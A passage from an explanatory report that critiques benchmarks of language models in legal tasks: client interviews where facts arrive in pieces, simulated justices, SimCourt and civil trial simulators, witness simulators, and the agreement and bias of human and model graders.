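These declines are between 6 and 13 per cent of the total scores, which *LexPilot* describes as limited, but they are large compared with what the models had gained from the interview. Questioning a cooperative client had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 0.051, and one mistake that the client later corrected removed 0.044 of that gain. Claude Opus 5 lost 78 per cent of its gain and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 56 per cent. Unless the questions ran out first, the correct facts were in the conversation by the end, so the models seem to have had trouble replacing what the client had said first.

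This matters in court because witnesses and clients often correct themselves. If the bakery's owner says she complained about the oven the next day, then remembers it was four days later, her lawyer must use the corrected date from then on, because the seller's lawyer will have the message that proves it.

### Facts that arrive in pieces

Both *LexPilot* transcripts are conversations, so comparing them can't show whether a model would do better with the same facts in a single message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this outside law in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. According to *SeDT* (2026), they split a complete instruction into pieces and revealed one per turn. Models did systematically worse when the information came in pieces, although the task stayed the same. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that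 accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, even though the model had all the information it needed by the end.

The tasks included programming, database queries, mathematics and summaries, and the pieces came in random order. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that a random order can create new problems, for example by telling the model to change a variable that hasn't been defined yet, so its experiments keep the pieces in a fixed order. The objection is reasonable for programming but weaker for law, where clients often mention the lawsuit before the contract and lawyers have to sort out the order.

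The original test was easier than an interview in another way. *Found in Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user never withdraws a statement, changes aims or brings in anything irrelevant. The model also receives the pieces without having to know what to ask for. The released test has only about 100 instructions per task, so it can't measure small differences precisely.

Training seems to reduce the weakness. Luo and colleagues trained models on school-level maths problems to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. Accuracy improved on problems that arrived in pieces, including harder maths and questions about long documents. *Found in Conversation* reports that training a model to match its own single-message answers can largely close the gap. Its models include Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller than the systems a law firm would use today.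 There seems to be no published retest on the largest models of 2026, which may already have improved.

For legal interviews, researchers could settle the matter by running each DLawBench case in three ways. The model would receive the client's whole account in one message, then the same account from a client who volunteers it over ten turns, and finally only the answers to its own questions. The memo and the graders would stay the same, which gives two separate losses:

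loss from spreading out the facts = score with one message − score with volunteered facts

loss from having to ask = score with volunteered facts − score in the interview

If the first loss were larger, a law firm could have the model write a corrected summary of the facts before starting the memo. If the second were larger, the summary would have the same gaps as the interview, so a lawyer would need to check the model's questions before the client left.

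## Do simulated trials resemble real ones?

A model's score in a simulated hearing indicates how well it would perform in court only if the simulation resembles a real hearing. The simulation can resemble one in its wording, in how the participants behave under pressure, or in its verdict. In the bakery's case, the wording is realistic if a lawyer would take the transcript for a genuine court record. The behaviour is realistic if, for instance, the judge reacts when the bakery's lawyer suddenly admits that the oven worked. The verdict is realistic if the simulated judge orders roughly what the real court ordered. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in separate experiments.

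### Simulated Supreme Court justices

When Unikowsky replayed his Supreme Court argument with Claude, the Justices' questions were fixed and could not change based on Claude's answers. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) instead had language models play the justices, to help lawyers who can't afford a rehearsal in front of former judges.

The test material, presented in March 2026, covers 62 cases and 168 stretches of argument. The stretches average 89 turns, and each starts with an advocate's opening statement. The model receives the facts, the legal question, the dialogue so far and the name of the justice who speaks next, and must write that justice's next words. The paper's appendix dates the cases to the 2024–25 session, but its main text places them in the first half of 2024. The earlier date would make it more likely that some models' training data included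 the arguments.

Five models worked from a prompt alone. Three of them also ran as agents that could search the case documents and look up a justice's voting record before replying, for a total of eight simulators.

A justice could reasonably ask many different questions at any point, so the researchers didn't grade the simulated replies by how closely they matched the real one. They tested realism using readers' preferences and a set of staged provocations. To judge usefulness in training, they looked at the legal issues the questions raised, the variety of questions, the logical errors they caught and their tone.

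The readers were law students and graduate researchers in AI and law. They saw the case and the dialogue so far, then chose the more realistic of two replies, called a tie or rejected both. Each simulator took part in 152 comparisons, as did the real transcript:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ 152

| Source of the reply | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 72 | 31 | 55.6% |
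| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 | 37 | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 46 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 41 | 49.3% |
| Real justices | 46 | 55 | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o, agent | 45 | 52 | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42 | 58 | 35.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 60 | 32.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 24 | 75 | 21.4% |

Four simulators finished above the real justices, but the justices did better than the table suggests. Neither reply earned credit when a reader rejected both, which lowers the average win rate to 42 per cent, and the justices are close to that. Their 46 wins and 55 losses could easily be chance. The sample of dialogue is also small, because the 152 comparisons with a real reply come from only 19 moments in the arguments. Each moment produced 36 pairs, eight of which included the real reply.

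Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues point out that they told the models to probe the advocate's argument, whereas real justices sometimes make neutral or procedural remarks. Someone reading a single turn may well find a sharp question more convincing than a remark about logistics. None of the readers had argued before an appeal court.

### Concessions that went unchallenged

For the staged provocations, GPT-4o wrote 150 remarks for the advocate to make just before the justice's turn. In 50, the advocate breaks courtroom decorum, in another 50 voices political opinions the justice is known to reject, and in the last 50 concedes a large part of the case. Another model then labeled whether the simulated justice had challenged each remark.

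Even the best simulators challenged fewer than 40 per cent of the breaches of decorum. The rates for the political remarks and the concessions were generally below 10 per cent, and only the Gemini versions pushed back much. In one test, the advocate suggested that everyone start wearing fedoras in court and added that the meaning of "final" isn't rocket science. The justice simulated by Llama objected to the flippancy, while the one simulated by GPT-4o only asked about the text of the rule.

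The readers' ratings couldn't have shown this weakness, because the readers judged replies to real advocates, who seldom insult the Court or abandon their own case. A simulator that asks a good question about the statute, whatever the advocate has just said, will look realistic nearly all the time. The measure of tone also missed the problem, because a model can ask a hostile question without noticing that the advocate has changed sides. Simulated questions were in fact more combative than real ones overall. Some readers did write that the prompt-only version of Gemini was too cooperative, but this flaw wasn't apparent from its win rate of 49.3 per cent.

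The exact rates are uncertain, partly because nobody measured how often real justices would stop to rebuke an advocate. Some might ignore a rude remark to save time. According to the paper, the grader applied each test to all the remarks. If the percentages are shares of all 150, a simulator that caught all 50 decorum breaches could score only 33 per cent. The finding on concessions is more reliable, since even then a score of 10 per cent would mean challenging at most 15 of the 50 concessions.

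The grader may also have been too strict. In one reply that the paper presents as a failure, Gemini's justice recalls the government's position in "your argument until a moment ago" and asks, "Is that still your position?" Most lawyers would regard that as a challenge.

### What the simulated justices asked

To measure coverage, a model listed the legal issues in 30 stretches of real argument. Each simulator then responded to the opening statement three times as each of the nine justices, producing 27 questions. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 per cent of the issues, but the best simulator covered only 41 per cent when a question had to address every part of an issue. A lawyer could therefore run a simulator repeatedly to find topics that might come up, but the questions would probably miss parts of some topics.

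The prompt-only version of gpt-oss-120b ranked first for issue coverage, although readers noticed that it often mistook which side the advocate represented. The same model was also used to judge which issues counted as covered, so the ranking relied on its evaluation of its own questions.

Real justices asked a wider range of questions than the simulators did. Under LegalBench's categories, the simulators mostly criticised the advocate's position or asked about its implications. The researchers compared each simulator's mix of questions with the real justices' mix using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical and grows the more they differ. The Gemini agent came closest overall. The gpt-oss-120b agent was the closest under LegalBench's categories (0.036) but the furthest away under categories from a Stetson University guide to oral argument (0.189),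 so the result depends heavily on the choice of categories. Some of the missing variety, such as jokes and remarks meant for other justices, hardly matters for practice.

The simulators were much better at catching bad logic. GPT-4o drafted 176 replies for advocates, each containing one of ten kinds of error, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The best simulators caught more than 80 per cent of the errors in seven of the ten kinds. In one example, an advocate claims that an employee from a majority group will always face discrimination, and the justice simulated by Gemini challenges the word "always". All the simulators had trouble catching misused numbers and unrepresentative samples.

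The most effective prompt told the model that it was judging a student competition and should point out even the smallest logical errors. Telling it to watch for concessions might also help. Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026), a blog post on the results, argues that publicising such weaknesses lets users adjust. For example, a lawyer who knows that the simulator overlooks concessions can ask a colleague to listen for them.

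### How SimCourt reaches a sentence

In criminal cases, researchers can compare a simulated verdict with the real prison term, fine or grant of probation. Zhang, Li and colleagues released SimCourt, a simulator of Chinese criminal trials, in August 2025. It starts with the defendant's details, the indictment and the evidence, then runs through five stages, from preparation to the final statement and judgment.

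Each participant is an agent with a profile that sets out its role and its task at each stage. Its short-term memory holds the dialogue from the current stage, and its long-term memory holds summaries of earlier ones. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each have one strategy for attacking the other side's case and another for protecting their own. The defendant has a strategy for defence, and the judge has one for investigating whatever could affect conviction or sentence.

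Before the trial, the agents search for similar cases and relevant laws to help write these strategies. After each stage, they revise the strategies and update their long-term memory. For example, if the defendant turns out to have surrendered voluntarily, the prosecutor can take that into account before the debate.

The main test used 200 cases, five for each of 40 common charges, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the roles. For prison terms, the researchers calculated

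relative error = |simulated term − real term| ÷ real term

and averaged it over the cases. A simulated sentence of 13 months has an error of 0.3 if the real one was 10 months. They also counted how often the simulated term fell within the same statutory range as the real one, a more lenient standard. If the range runs up to three years, 30 months is as good an answer as 10. For probation and fines, the accuracy scores cover only whether the judge imposed them.

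The table includes an ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of SimCourt at a time. PLJP is a rival system that retrieves and analyses similar cases without staging a trial.

| System | Error in prison term | Correct prison range | Probation accuracy | Fine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.445 | 0.850 | 0.470 | 0.660 |
| PLJP | 0.536 | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.725 |
| SimCourt without the trial | 0.413 | 0.870 | 0.505 | 0.680 |
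| SimCourt without memory | 0.370 | 0.850 | 0.695 | 0.830 |
| SimCourt without strategy | 0.424 | 0.880 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| SimCourt | 0.350 | 0.880 | 0.730 | 0.835 |

Removing the simulated trial cut SimCourt's accuracy on probation from 0.730 (146 correct cases) to 0.505 (101 cases), about the same as a coin toss. The drop is far too large to be chance. The trial may help because the defence lawyer can ask for probation during the debate, which forces the judge to consider it. On the prison range, SimCourt got only two more cases right with the trial than without it.

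A system can get probation right without staging a trial, though. PLJP did so in 138 cases, just eight fewer than SimCourt. AgentCourt, which stages a debate, was correct in only 100 when it ran on the same model. How well a system analyzes the case evidently matters more than whether it holds a hearing.

### Could the answers have leaked?

SimCourt searches for cases with LegalOne, a commercial service that shares its name with the LegalOne-8B model and draws on more than two million legal documents. If the real judgment in a test case were among them, the agents could look up the sentence. Zhang, Li and colleagues state that the collection contains none of the test cases. They also gave PLJP and the other rival systems the same search tools, so any test judgments in the collection would have helped those systems too.

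Excluding the judgment itself may not be enough, because the collection could still contain an appeal in the same case or the judgment against an accomplice whom another court tried separately. The test cases also come from a public dataset that may have been in DeepSeek-V3's training data.

The indictment could reveal the real sentence more directly. In a firearms case that the paper reproduces, the real and simulated prosecutors both ask for exactly ten months in prison. The input may therefore have included the real recommendation, which a court would normally adopt after a guilty plea. That case is one of 20 recorded trials in a separate test, so it doesn't prove that the 200 main cases had the same problem. DeepSeek-V3's average error of 44.5 per cent when sentencing alone suggests that the recommendation was often missing or that the model ignored it. Rerunning the 200 cases without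 recommended sentences would show how much the recommendations had helped.

### Why experts preferred the simulated trials

The 20 recorded trials came from China's public trial website and averaged 37 minutes. The researchers transcribed them and simulated the same cases with SimCourt. Three experts who had passed the national legal exam then read each pair of transcripts in random order. On each of 30 points, they chose the better transcript or called a draw. The table shows the results for some of these points, as percentages of the 20 cases.

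| Point | SimCourt better | Draw | Real trial better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge overall | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Prosecutor overall | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence lawyer overall | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's legal citations in the debate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's impartial interventions in the debate | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Judge's control of the legality of cross-examination | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Lawfulness of the prosecutor's questions | 40 | 45 | 15 |

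The real participants did not do better than the agents on any of the 30 points. Zhang, Li and colleagues say in the published July 2026 version of their paper, *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agents System*, that the agents outperform real judges and lawyers in many respects.

The scoring made a decisive win more likely because it ignored draws when combining the three experts' choices. If two experts saw no difference and the third preferred SimCourt, SimCourt won the point. This can't explain the 100 to 0 result on the main ratings, but it probably reduced the number of draws elsewhere.

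The written format is a better explanation. A model produces complete sentences, while a transcript of real speech preserves false starts and shortcuts. Many of the 30 points are for qualities that are easy to see on paper, such as precise terminology and logical rigour. Changing the order of the transcripts doesn't hide their origin from an expert who knows how people talk in court. The paper doesn't report whether the experts could tell which was which.

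Real lawyers may also have good reasons to say less. In the firearms case, the defendant had brought the gun to the police and admitted guilt. The real defence lawyer accepted the recommended ten months and asked for probation. SimCourt's lawyer argued for no more than six months, citing the surrender and a psychiatric assessment. The paper treats the longer argument as the better one. But a lawyer with a favourable recommendation from the prosecutor may prefer not to reopen it, and a court that has read the file doesn't need to hear all of it again.

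The agents were weaker at keeping the hearing lawful. In a drugs case, the real judge had the defendant verify a signed statement and formally accepted the evidence. The simulated judge left out the formal steps. The simulated prosecutor asked the defendant a leading question about letting three people use drugs in a bedroom, and the defendant immediately agreed. None of the 30 points covers the defendant's behaviour, so the experts' scores don't show that simulated defendants resist, hesitate or change their accounts as real ones do.

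### Civil verdicts under changed conditions

Chen and colleagues released their civil simulator in June 2026. It simulates a judge, a plaintiff and a defendant, and it has a memory that summarises the important stages and a search over more than 17,000 legal provisions. They tested it on 100 Chinese cases by comparing its judgments with the real ones. They used the weighted score, in which agreement with the real conclusion has the largest weight. The scores appear to be out of 10.

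| Model acting as judge | Directly from the facts | After a simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.11 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek | 4.68 | 5.03 |
| GLM | 4.98 | 5.31 |

All three models came slightly closer to the real judgments after a simulated trial. Kimi-K2.5 improved at deciding who was liable and for what share (5.44 to 5.86), but its agreement with the real conclusion fell from 5.31 to 5.25. Some of the improvement may come from extra documents, because the simulation could use the complaint, the defence and the evidence, while a model working directly had only the facts of the case. The researchers could check this by giving the model those documents in a single message.

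The simulated judge also received the facts the real court had established, help that a real judge never gets. When the researchers removed those facts in a test on 30 cases, the score fell from 5.47 to 4.95.

They changed 12 other conditions in the same way, one at a time:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard simulation | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Emphasis on local regulations | 5.44 |
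| Search limited to the Civil Code | 5.31 |
| Pressure from public opinion | 5.14 |
| No search for laws | 5.09 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Highly empathetic judge | 4.91 |
| Judge under pressure to close cases | 4.89 |
| Formalist judge | 4.84 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 |
| Judge who puts substance over form | 4.57 |

Chen and colleagues argue that these changes are systematic and easy to interpret, which supports the simulator's reliability. They note, for example, that real legal decisions also depend on the order of the evidence. But nearly every change lowered the score, including opposite instructions to be formalist and to put substance first. That may mean only that the standard instructions worked best. To show that an impatient simulated judge resembles an impatient real one, the researchers would need to check whether real judges working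 under comparable pressure make the same kinds of mistake in their judgments.

The plaintiff's effect also has more than one explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger plaintiff sets out the claims more clearly, which helps the judge organise the decision. But if plaintiffs won most of these cases in the real trials, anything that biased the simulated judge towards them would also raise the score. Separate results for the cases that plaintiffs won and lost would help to decide between these explanations.

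Weaker summaries of the hearing also led to worse verdicts. When Qwen3-32B replaced Kimi-K2.5 as the model that wrote the summaries, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.07, although the models for the judge and the parties stayed the same. That drop of 0.40 is larger than any of the three judges' gains from the simulated trial. J1-Eval's criminal scores also shifted sharply when the environment model changed, so verdicts in these systems depend on much more than the model acting as judge.

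### Witnesses under questioning

A witness has to stay consistent while an opposing lawyer looks for weaknesses. *Design and Evaluation of a Courtroom Examination AI Simulation System* (Liao, 2025), a pilot study from Taiwan, describes a simulated forensic expert built from the file of a murder case used in a mock trial at a New Taipei court. Instructions of more than 10,000 characters tell the model to cooperate with the side that called it and to be guarded under cross-examination, with hesitations, vague answers and small corrections.

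Two customised models and a version of GPT-4.1 with only basic instructions answered the same 50 questions that a person had answered in the mock trial. Five raters, three of them legal experts with courtroom experience, scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. The customised GPT-4.1 scored 4.6 both for adapting to the situation and for sounding human, while the basic version scored 3.0 and 2.9. Raters liked that the customised version gave replies such as "not necessarily" when a lawyer tried to lead it.

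These scores are evidence that instructions can make a simulated witness sound more natural. They don't show how closely the witness resembled a person, because the raters first had to pick out the human transcript, which then automatically received a score of 5.0. The human answers came from a mock trial, where the witness had nothing at stake. Since the questions were fixed, no lawyer could press the model when it gave a vague answer.

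Liao describes the study as exploratory but also reports that the two differences are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With five raters, the usual two-sided version of the test can't produce that result. Each rater can favour either transcript, which gives 2^5 = 32 possible patterns, so even if all five agree,

p = 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625.

A newer system lets the questions affect the witness. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, present WitnessSim, a simulator for practising depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. It represents the witness by six numbers for qualities such as composure, knowledge and agreeableness, and updates them after each question. The update depends partly on

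stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity of the topic + 0.2 if the question is leading.

The system calculates the pressure value by counting forceful words and phrases. A mildly worded question that discredits the witness's story could therefore cause little stress, unless it is leading or touches a topic the system lists as sensitive.

Three lawyers compared short passages of real and simulated testimony. An associate preferred the simulated version in 15 of 50 passages and the real one in 10. For a senior litigator, the counts were 16 and 14 out of 49. Both called most of the rest ties. A third lawyer, who had worked on legal simulations, chose the real testimony in 45 of 50 passages and never chose the simulated one. This lawyer and the associate had read the same 50 passages, so the text contained signs of a model that a reader who knew what to look for could recognize.

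In the pressure tests, WitnessSim's simulated witnesses mostly behaved as their designers intended. Of 300 cooperative witnesses, 297 did not accept full personal blame when the lawyer pushed them to. Combative witnesses gave a usable answer in 97.7 per cent of tests and nearly always stayed hostile while doing so. But these tests don't show whether real witnesses would behave the same way. DLawBench's check on its simulated clients has the same limit.

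Vetticaden and colleagues compared real and simulated depositions more directly, using a model's internal activity to estimate how emotion rose and fell in each. The two patterns were only weakly correlated (0.148 on average), and the simulated witnesses' emotions changed more smoothly and within a narrower range. *A Dynamical-Systems Approach to Generative Witness Simulation for Legal Training*, a companion paper, also found that simulated depositions were less emotionally intense than real ones. The measure is experimental, but the results suggest that a lawyer who practised on WitnessSim might be unprepared for a witness who suddenly loses composure.

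### Why one match doesn't guarantee another

DeepSeek-V3 chose a prison term in the correct range in 170 of SimCourt's 200 cases without any hearing. A correct prison term therefore can't show that the simulated lawyers behaved realistically, because the model can often reach it from the case file alone. A simulation could also reproduce a hearing faithfully and still end in a different verdict, because two competent courts can hear the same arguments and decide differently, as the two courts did in the Chinese work-injury case.

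Realistic wording is weak evidence of realistic behaviour because most moments in a hearing are routine. Readers who sample a few turns will rarely see an advocate concede the case or a witness contradict earlier testimony, yet such moments can decide a trial. Nobody has reported whether the hearings that looked best also produced the most accurate sentences. SimCourt's results can't show this because the experts compared the conduct of 20 trials, while the accuracy figures come from the separate set of 200 cases.

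How a simulated trial should resemble a real one depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict a sentence needs an accurate verdict and can ignore stilted dialogue. Testing a model's skill as an advocate requires other participants who respond properly to what it says. If the model represents the bakery and admits during the debate that the oven worked, the seller's lawyer should use the admission and the judge should ask about it. If both ignore it, the bakery may still win, and a grader who looks only at the outcome will credit the model for winning a case it should have lost.

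## How reliable are lawyers and language models as graders?

A grader has to read and mark most of what happens in a hearing or an interview, and two competent graders may disagree about the same transcript. A grader may also miss an error of law because the speech containing it sounds good.

### AgentCourt's law-firm review

*AgentCourt* had legal professionals from a law firm compare debates between its trained lawyer agent, which had notes from 1,000 simulated cases, and other models. They reviewed 40 cases, with the agent acting for the plaintiff in 20 and for the defendant in 20. The cases covered contract, tort, family and property disputes. For each debate, the reviewers recorded a win, tie or loss on three qualities:

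- *Cognitive agility:* understanding the opponent's arguments, finding their weaknesses and answering them.
- *Professional knowledge:* citing the law accurately, understanding its principles and putting arguments clearly.
- *Logical rigour:* arguing consistently and in a sensible order.

The table shows how often the lawyers preferred the trained agent.

| Opponent | Quality | Win rate | 95% interval |
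|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with search | Agility and knowledge (same rate for each) | 70.0% | 55 to 82% |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 75.0% | 60 to 86% |
| Agent with notes from 200 cases | Knowledge | 80.0% | 65 to 90% |
| Agent with notes from 500 cases | Knowledge | 52.5% | 37 to 67% |

The intervals are wide because 40 debates are few. For 28 wins out of 40, the simplest formula gives

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 40) = 0.70 ± 0.14,

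or 56 to 84 per cent. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples and gives 55 to 82 per cent. The trained agent was therefore probably better than the version with search, but its true advantage could be slight or very large.

A 70 per cent win rate is more impressive if the other 30 per cent were ties than if they were losses. Without ties, the agent needed at least 27 wins out of 40 for its result to differ significantly from an even split.

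The researchers also removed each of the agent's three collections of notes in turn. The published win rates make most sense as the full agent's wins against the reduced version. Against the version without legal provisions, the rates were 57.5 per cent for agility and 65.0 per cent for both knowledge and rigour. Against the version without past cases, they were 52.5 per cent for both agility and rigour and 60.0 per cent for knowledge. Against the version without debate experience, the rate for agility was 62.5 per cent.

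*AgentCourt* concludes from this last figure that experience is particularly important for agility. But 62.5 per cent is 25 wins, compared with 23 against the version without legal provisions and 21 against the version without past cases. None of these results reaches 27 wins, so they can't show which notes matter most.

Having the agent argue for both sides was sensible, since it stops a general advantage for plaintiffs from deciding the result. But the paper describes the 40 cases as distinct, so the agent could have drawn the stronger side more often than its opponents did. Running every case twice with the sides exchanged would have been better still, because it would have prevented this.

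*AgentCourt* doesn't report how many lawyers took part, whether they knew which speeches came from the trained agent, or how often they agreed. The intervals account only for chance in the selection of cases, not for differences between lawyers. If two lawyers did all the reviewing and both liked long speeches, two others might have produced a different result from the same 40 debates. Salinas and colleagues, by contrast, hid the source of each answer and reported all sixteen professors' preferences.

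### Agreement and kappa

GPT-4o-mini also graded the debates on the same three qualities. Its overall results were fairly close to the lawyers'. For example, it gave the full agent a win rate of 72.5 per cent for knowledge against the agent with notes from 200 cases, compared with 80.0 per cent from the lawyers.

These rates correspond to 29 and 32 wins in 40 debates. Despite the similar totals, the lawyers and the model could have agreed on whether the agent won in as few as 21 debates or as many as 37. A reader needs the results for each debate to know how often they agreed.

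Even then, the percentage of agreement can mislead, because graders who give nearly everything a pass will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a lawyer and a model grader each check 100 rubric items from interviews with the bakery's owner. About half the items are met in one set of interviews, and nearly all are met in the other.

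| | Half the items met | Most items met |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the item as met | 45 | 85 |
| Only the lawyer does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the model does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second set, each grader marks 90 per cent of items as met, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them by chance. Their actual agreement is only eight points higher. The lawyer marked ten items as unmet, and the model agreed on five of them.

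### Ten-point marks in J1-Eval

Jia and colleagues also had their seven legally trained raters check GPT-4o's grading. The raters gave 840 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had produced each case.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the distance between two marks, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Agreement between GPT-4o and the legally trained readers was 0.60. Among the readers it averaged 0.59, with a spread of 0.16. GPT-4o's marks therefore seem to agree with a legally trained reader's about as well as another such reader's would. But the readers often disagreed with each other, and matching them does not make GPT-4o's marks correct.

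The comparison may also be slightly biased toward GPT-4o. For at least part of the analysis, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest human marks for each case and averaged the other five. An average is less erratic than one person's marks, so it is easier to agree with.

Jia and colleagues also report that human and model marks differed by 0.03 points on average. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was neither harsher nor more lenient than people overall, but individual marks could still have differed widely. For example, if GPT-4o gives one complaint 9 when people give it 5, and another 3 when people give it 7, the average difference is zero even though both marks differ by four points.

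The standard deviation of the differences was 3.32 points, and 78.4 per cent of cases fell within that distance. The researchers take this to mean the differences are under control, but more than one case in five had a gap of over 3.32 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

For civil hearings the standard deviation was 5.46, which is strangely high, because two people each picking marks from 1 to 10 at random would produce only about 4.1. Jia and colleagues explain that civil hearings have longer texts and more measures to mark. They may have added up the differences on several measures, in which case 5.46 isn't on the ten-point scale.

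Some of these errors cancel out when a benchmark averages many cases. If GPT-4o's marks for 93 civil judgments differ from human marks at random with a standard deviation of 3.32, the error in a model's average is about

3.32 ÷ √93 = 0.34 points out of 10.

The standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.49, which gives a 95 per cent margin of nearly one point, or nearly ten on the 100-point scale. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.7 on civil judgments was 7.3 points, which is within that margin. The estimate is rough and probably too high, since an unfinished hearing is easy to mark and the grader may make the same mistake about both models. Even so, human graders might not have ranked the two models in the same order. A law firm that uses a model grader to check a single draft can't reduce the grader's error by averaging over many drafts.

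### Yes-or-no items in DLawBench

Zhang, Shi and colleagues found much closer agreement in DLawBench, their test of client interviews. Their graders give a 0 or a 1 for whether the model asked each listed question and whether the memo covered each listed legal point, instead of marking the interview or the memo out of ten.

Ten legal experts checked 422 of these decisions from 40 interviews, with three experts assigned to each interview. The graders matched the experts' majority vote on 95.5 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.848. Kappa among the experts was 0.753 for the legal points and 0.792 for the questions.

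If every expert were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three about 93.6 per cent of the time, about two points less often than the graders did. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.4 per cent of items, six points below the graders, but that gap overstates the graders' advantage because a majority vote corrects a mistake made by only one expert. The graders were also a panel of up to three models, which removes some of the individual models' mistakes.

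Narrow items probably explain much of the difference from J1-Eval. In the work-injury case, two graders can check the transcript to see whether the model asked when the worker left hospital. To mark the whole memo out of ten, they would have to decide how much failing to ask matters compared with a good explanation of the settlement. Two lawyers who notice the same strengths and weaknesses could reasonably give it 6 and 8.

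However, the kappas are not strictly comparable, because only J1-Eval's is weighted and the two tests use different tasks, graders and people. Researchers could measure how much the format matters by having the same lawyers and models mark the same memos in both formats.

Narrow items also leave a lot of judgment to whoever writes the list. Graders would easily agree that a model hadn't subpoenaed phone records during a client interview, but their agreement wouldn't make that DLawBench item fairer.

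The published check covers only the listed questions and legal points. But half of the legal reasoning score comes from fact resolution, which can require more interpretation, so 95.5 per cent may be too high for the score as a whole.

Individual graders were less consistent than the panel. When all three models grade an interview, the panel's score is the median of their scores. Zhang, Shi and colleagues calculated that using the mean instead would move just over half of the scores by more than 0.05, both for the questions and for the legal points. In a case with seven items, if one grader disagrees with the other two on one item, the mean moves by 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05. Disagreements of roughly that size or larger were therefore common, and a developer who used one grader to save money would get noticeably different scores for single interviews.

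### Graders from the same family

A model grader may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. In *AgentCourt*, GPT-4o-mini was both the grader and the model inside the trained lawyer agent. This matters less when the opponent also runs on GPT-4o-mini, because both styles should resemble the grader's, and more when the opponent is a legal-specific model from another developer. The lawyers' reviews are some protection against this bias, but without their results for each debate, nobody can tell whether the model's judgments favoured the agent when they differed from the lawyers'.

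The grading instructions list "response speed" under cognitive agility, but a grader can't judge speed from a transcript. They also ask whether the plaintiff or the defendant won on each quality, so a lawyer with a strong case may get credit for the facts rather than for skill.

In J1-Eval, GPT-4o graded the civil hearings, including its own, and ranked itself first for both judgments and legal reasoning. A program marked the articles of law cited in the same hearings, and GPT-4o scored lower on these than Claude 3.7 and Qwen3-32B. This is consistent with GPT-4o favouring its own writing, but in the criminal trials it gave Claude 3.7 a score of 72.8 for reasoning and itself only 42.8. GPT-4o may instead be better at explaining civil decisions than at finding the right article. Having a model from another company regrade the same transcripts would help to show whether GPT-4o favours its own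 writing.

DLawBench reduces this risk by using graders from three companies: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A grader doesn't score models from its own company, and those models receive the mean of the other two graders' scores.

This is a clear improvement, but it means that different models have different graders. Claude and Gemini grade GPT-5.5, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 all grade Kimi-K2.6. If GPT-5.1 were the strictest of the three, OpenAI's models would benefit from not being graded by it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues keep each grader's scores, so they could check this by comparing the scores that the three graders gave to models from other companies.

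### Evidence from debate speeches

Research on competitive debating has far more human ratings than any of these legal tests. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 opening speeches about public policy questions, such as whether to ban anonymous posts. The speeches averaged about 600 words, and 15 people had rated each one from 1 to 5. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and older computer systems produced or assembled the rest.

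Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse, but above that size a more advanced model wasn't always a better grader. OpenAI's o3, for example, did worse than several others.

The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks, and the size of the gap varied. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches written by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average. Adding a fixed amount to every mark therefore wouldn't make the model's scores match people's.

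A harsh grader is a bigger problem for a benchmark with a pass mark than for one that only ranks models, because a grader two points harsher than people will fail work that they would accept.

A grader with a higher kappa can also be worse at ranking. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B because its marks were spread more like the human ones, but it was worse at putting speeches in the right order. A developer who chose a grader by kappa alone might therefore pick the one that ranks models less accurately.

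Sternlicht and colleagues also had five of the better graders mark new speeches by GPT-4.1, and the graders rated these above the speeches by expert debaters. The graders came from Anthropic, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, so bias toward their own company's models can't fully explain the result. They may all have given higher marks to the same polished written style, which could also have influenced the human experts who preferred SimCourt's transcripts to real trials.

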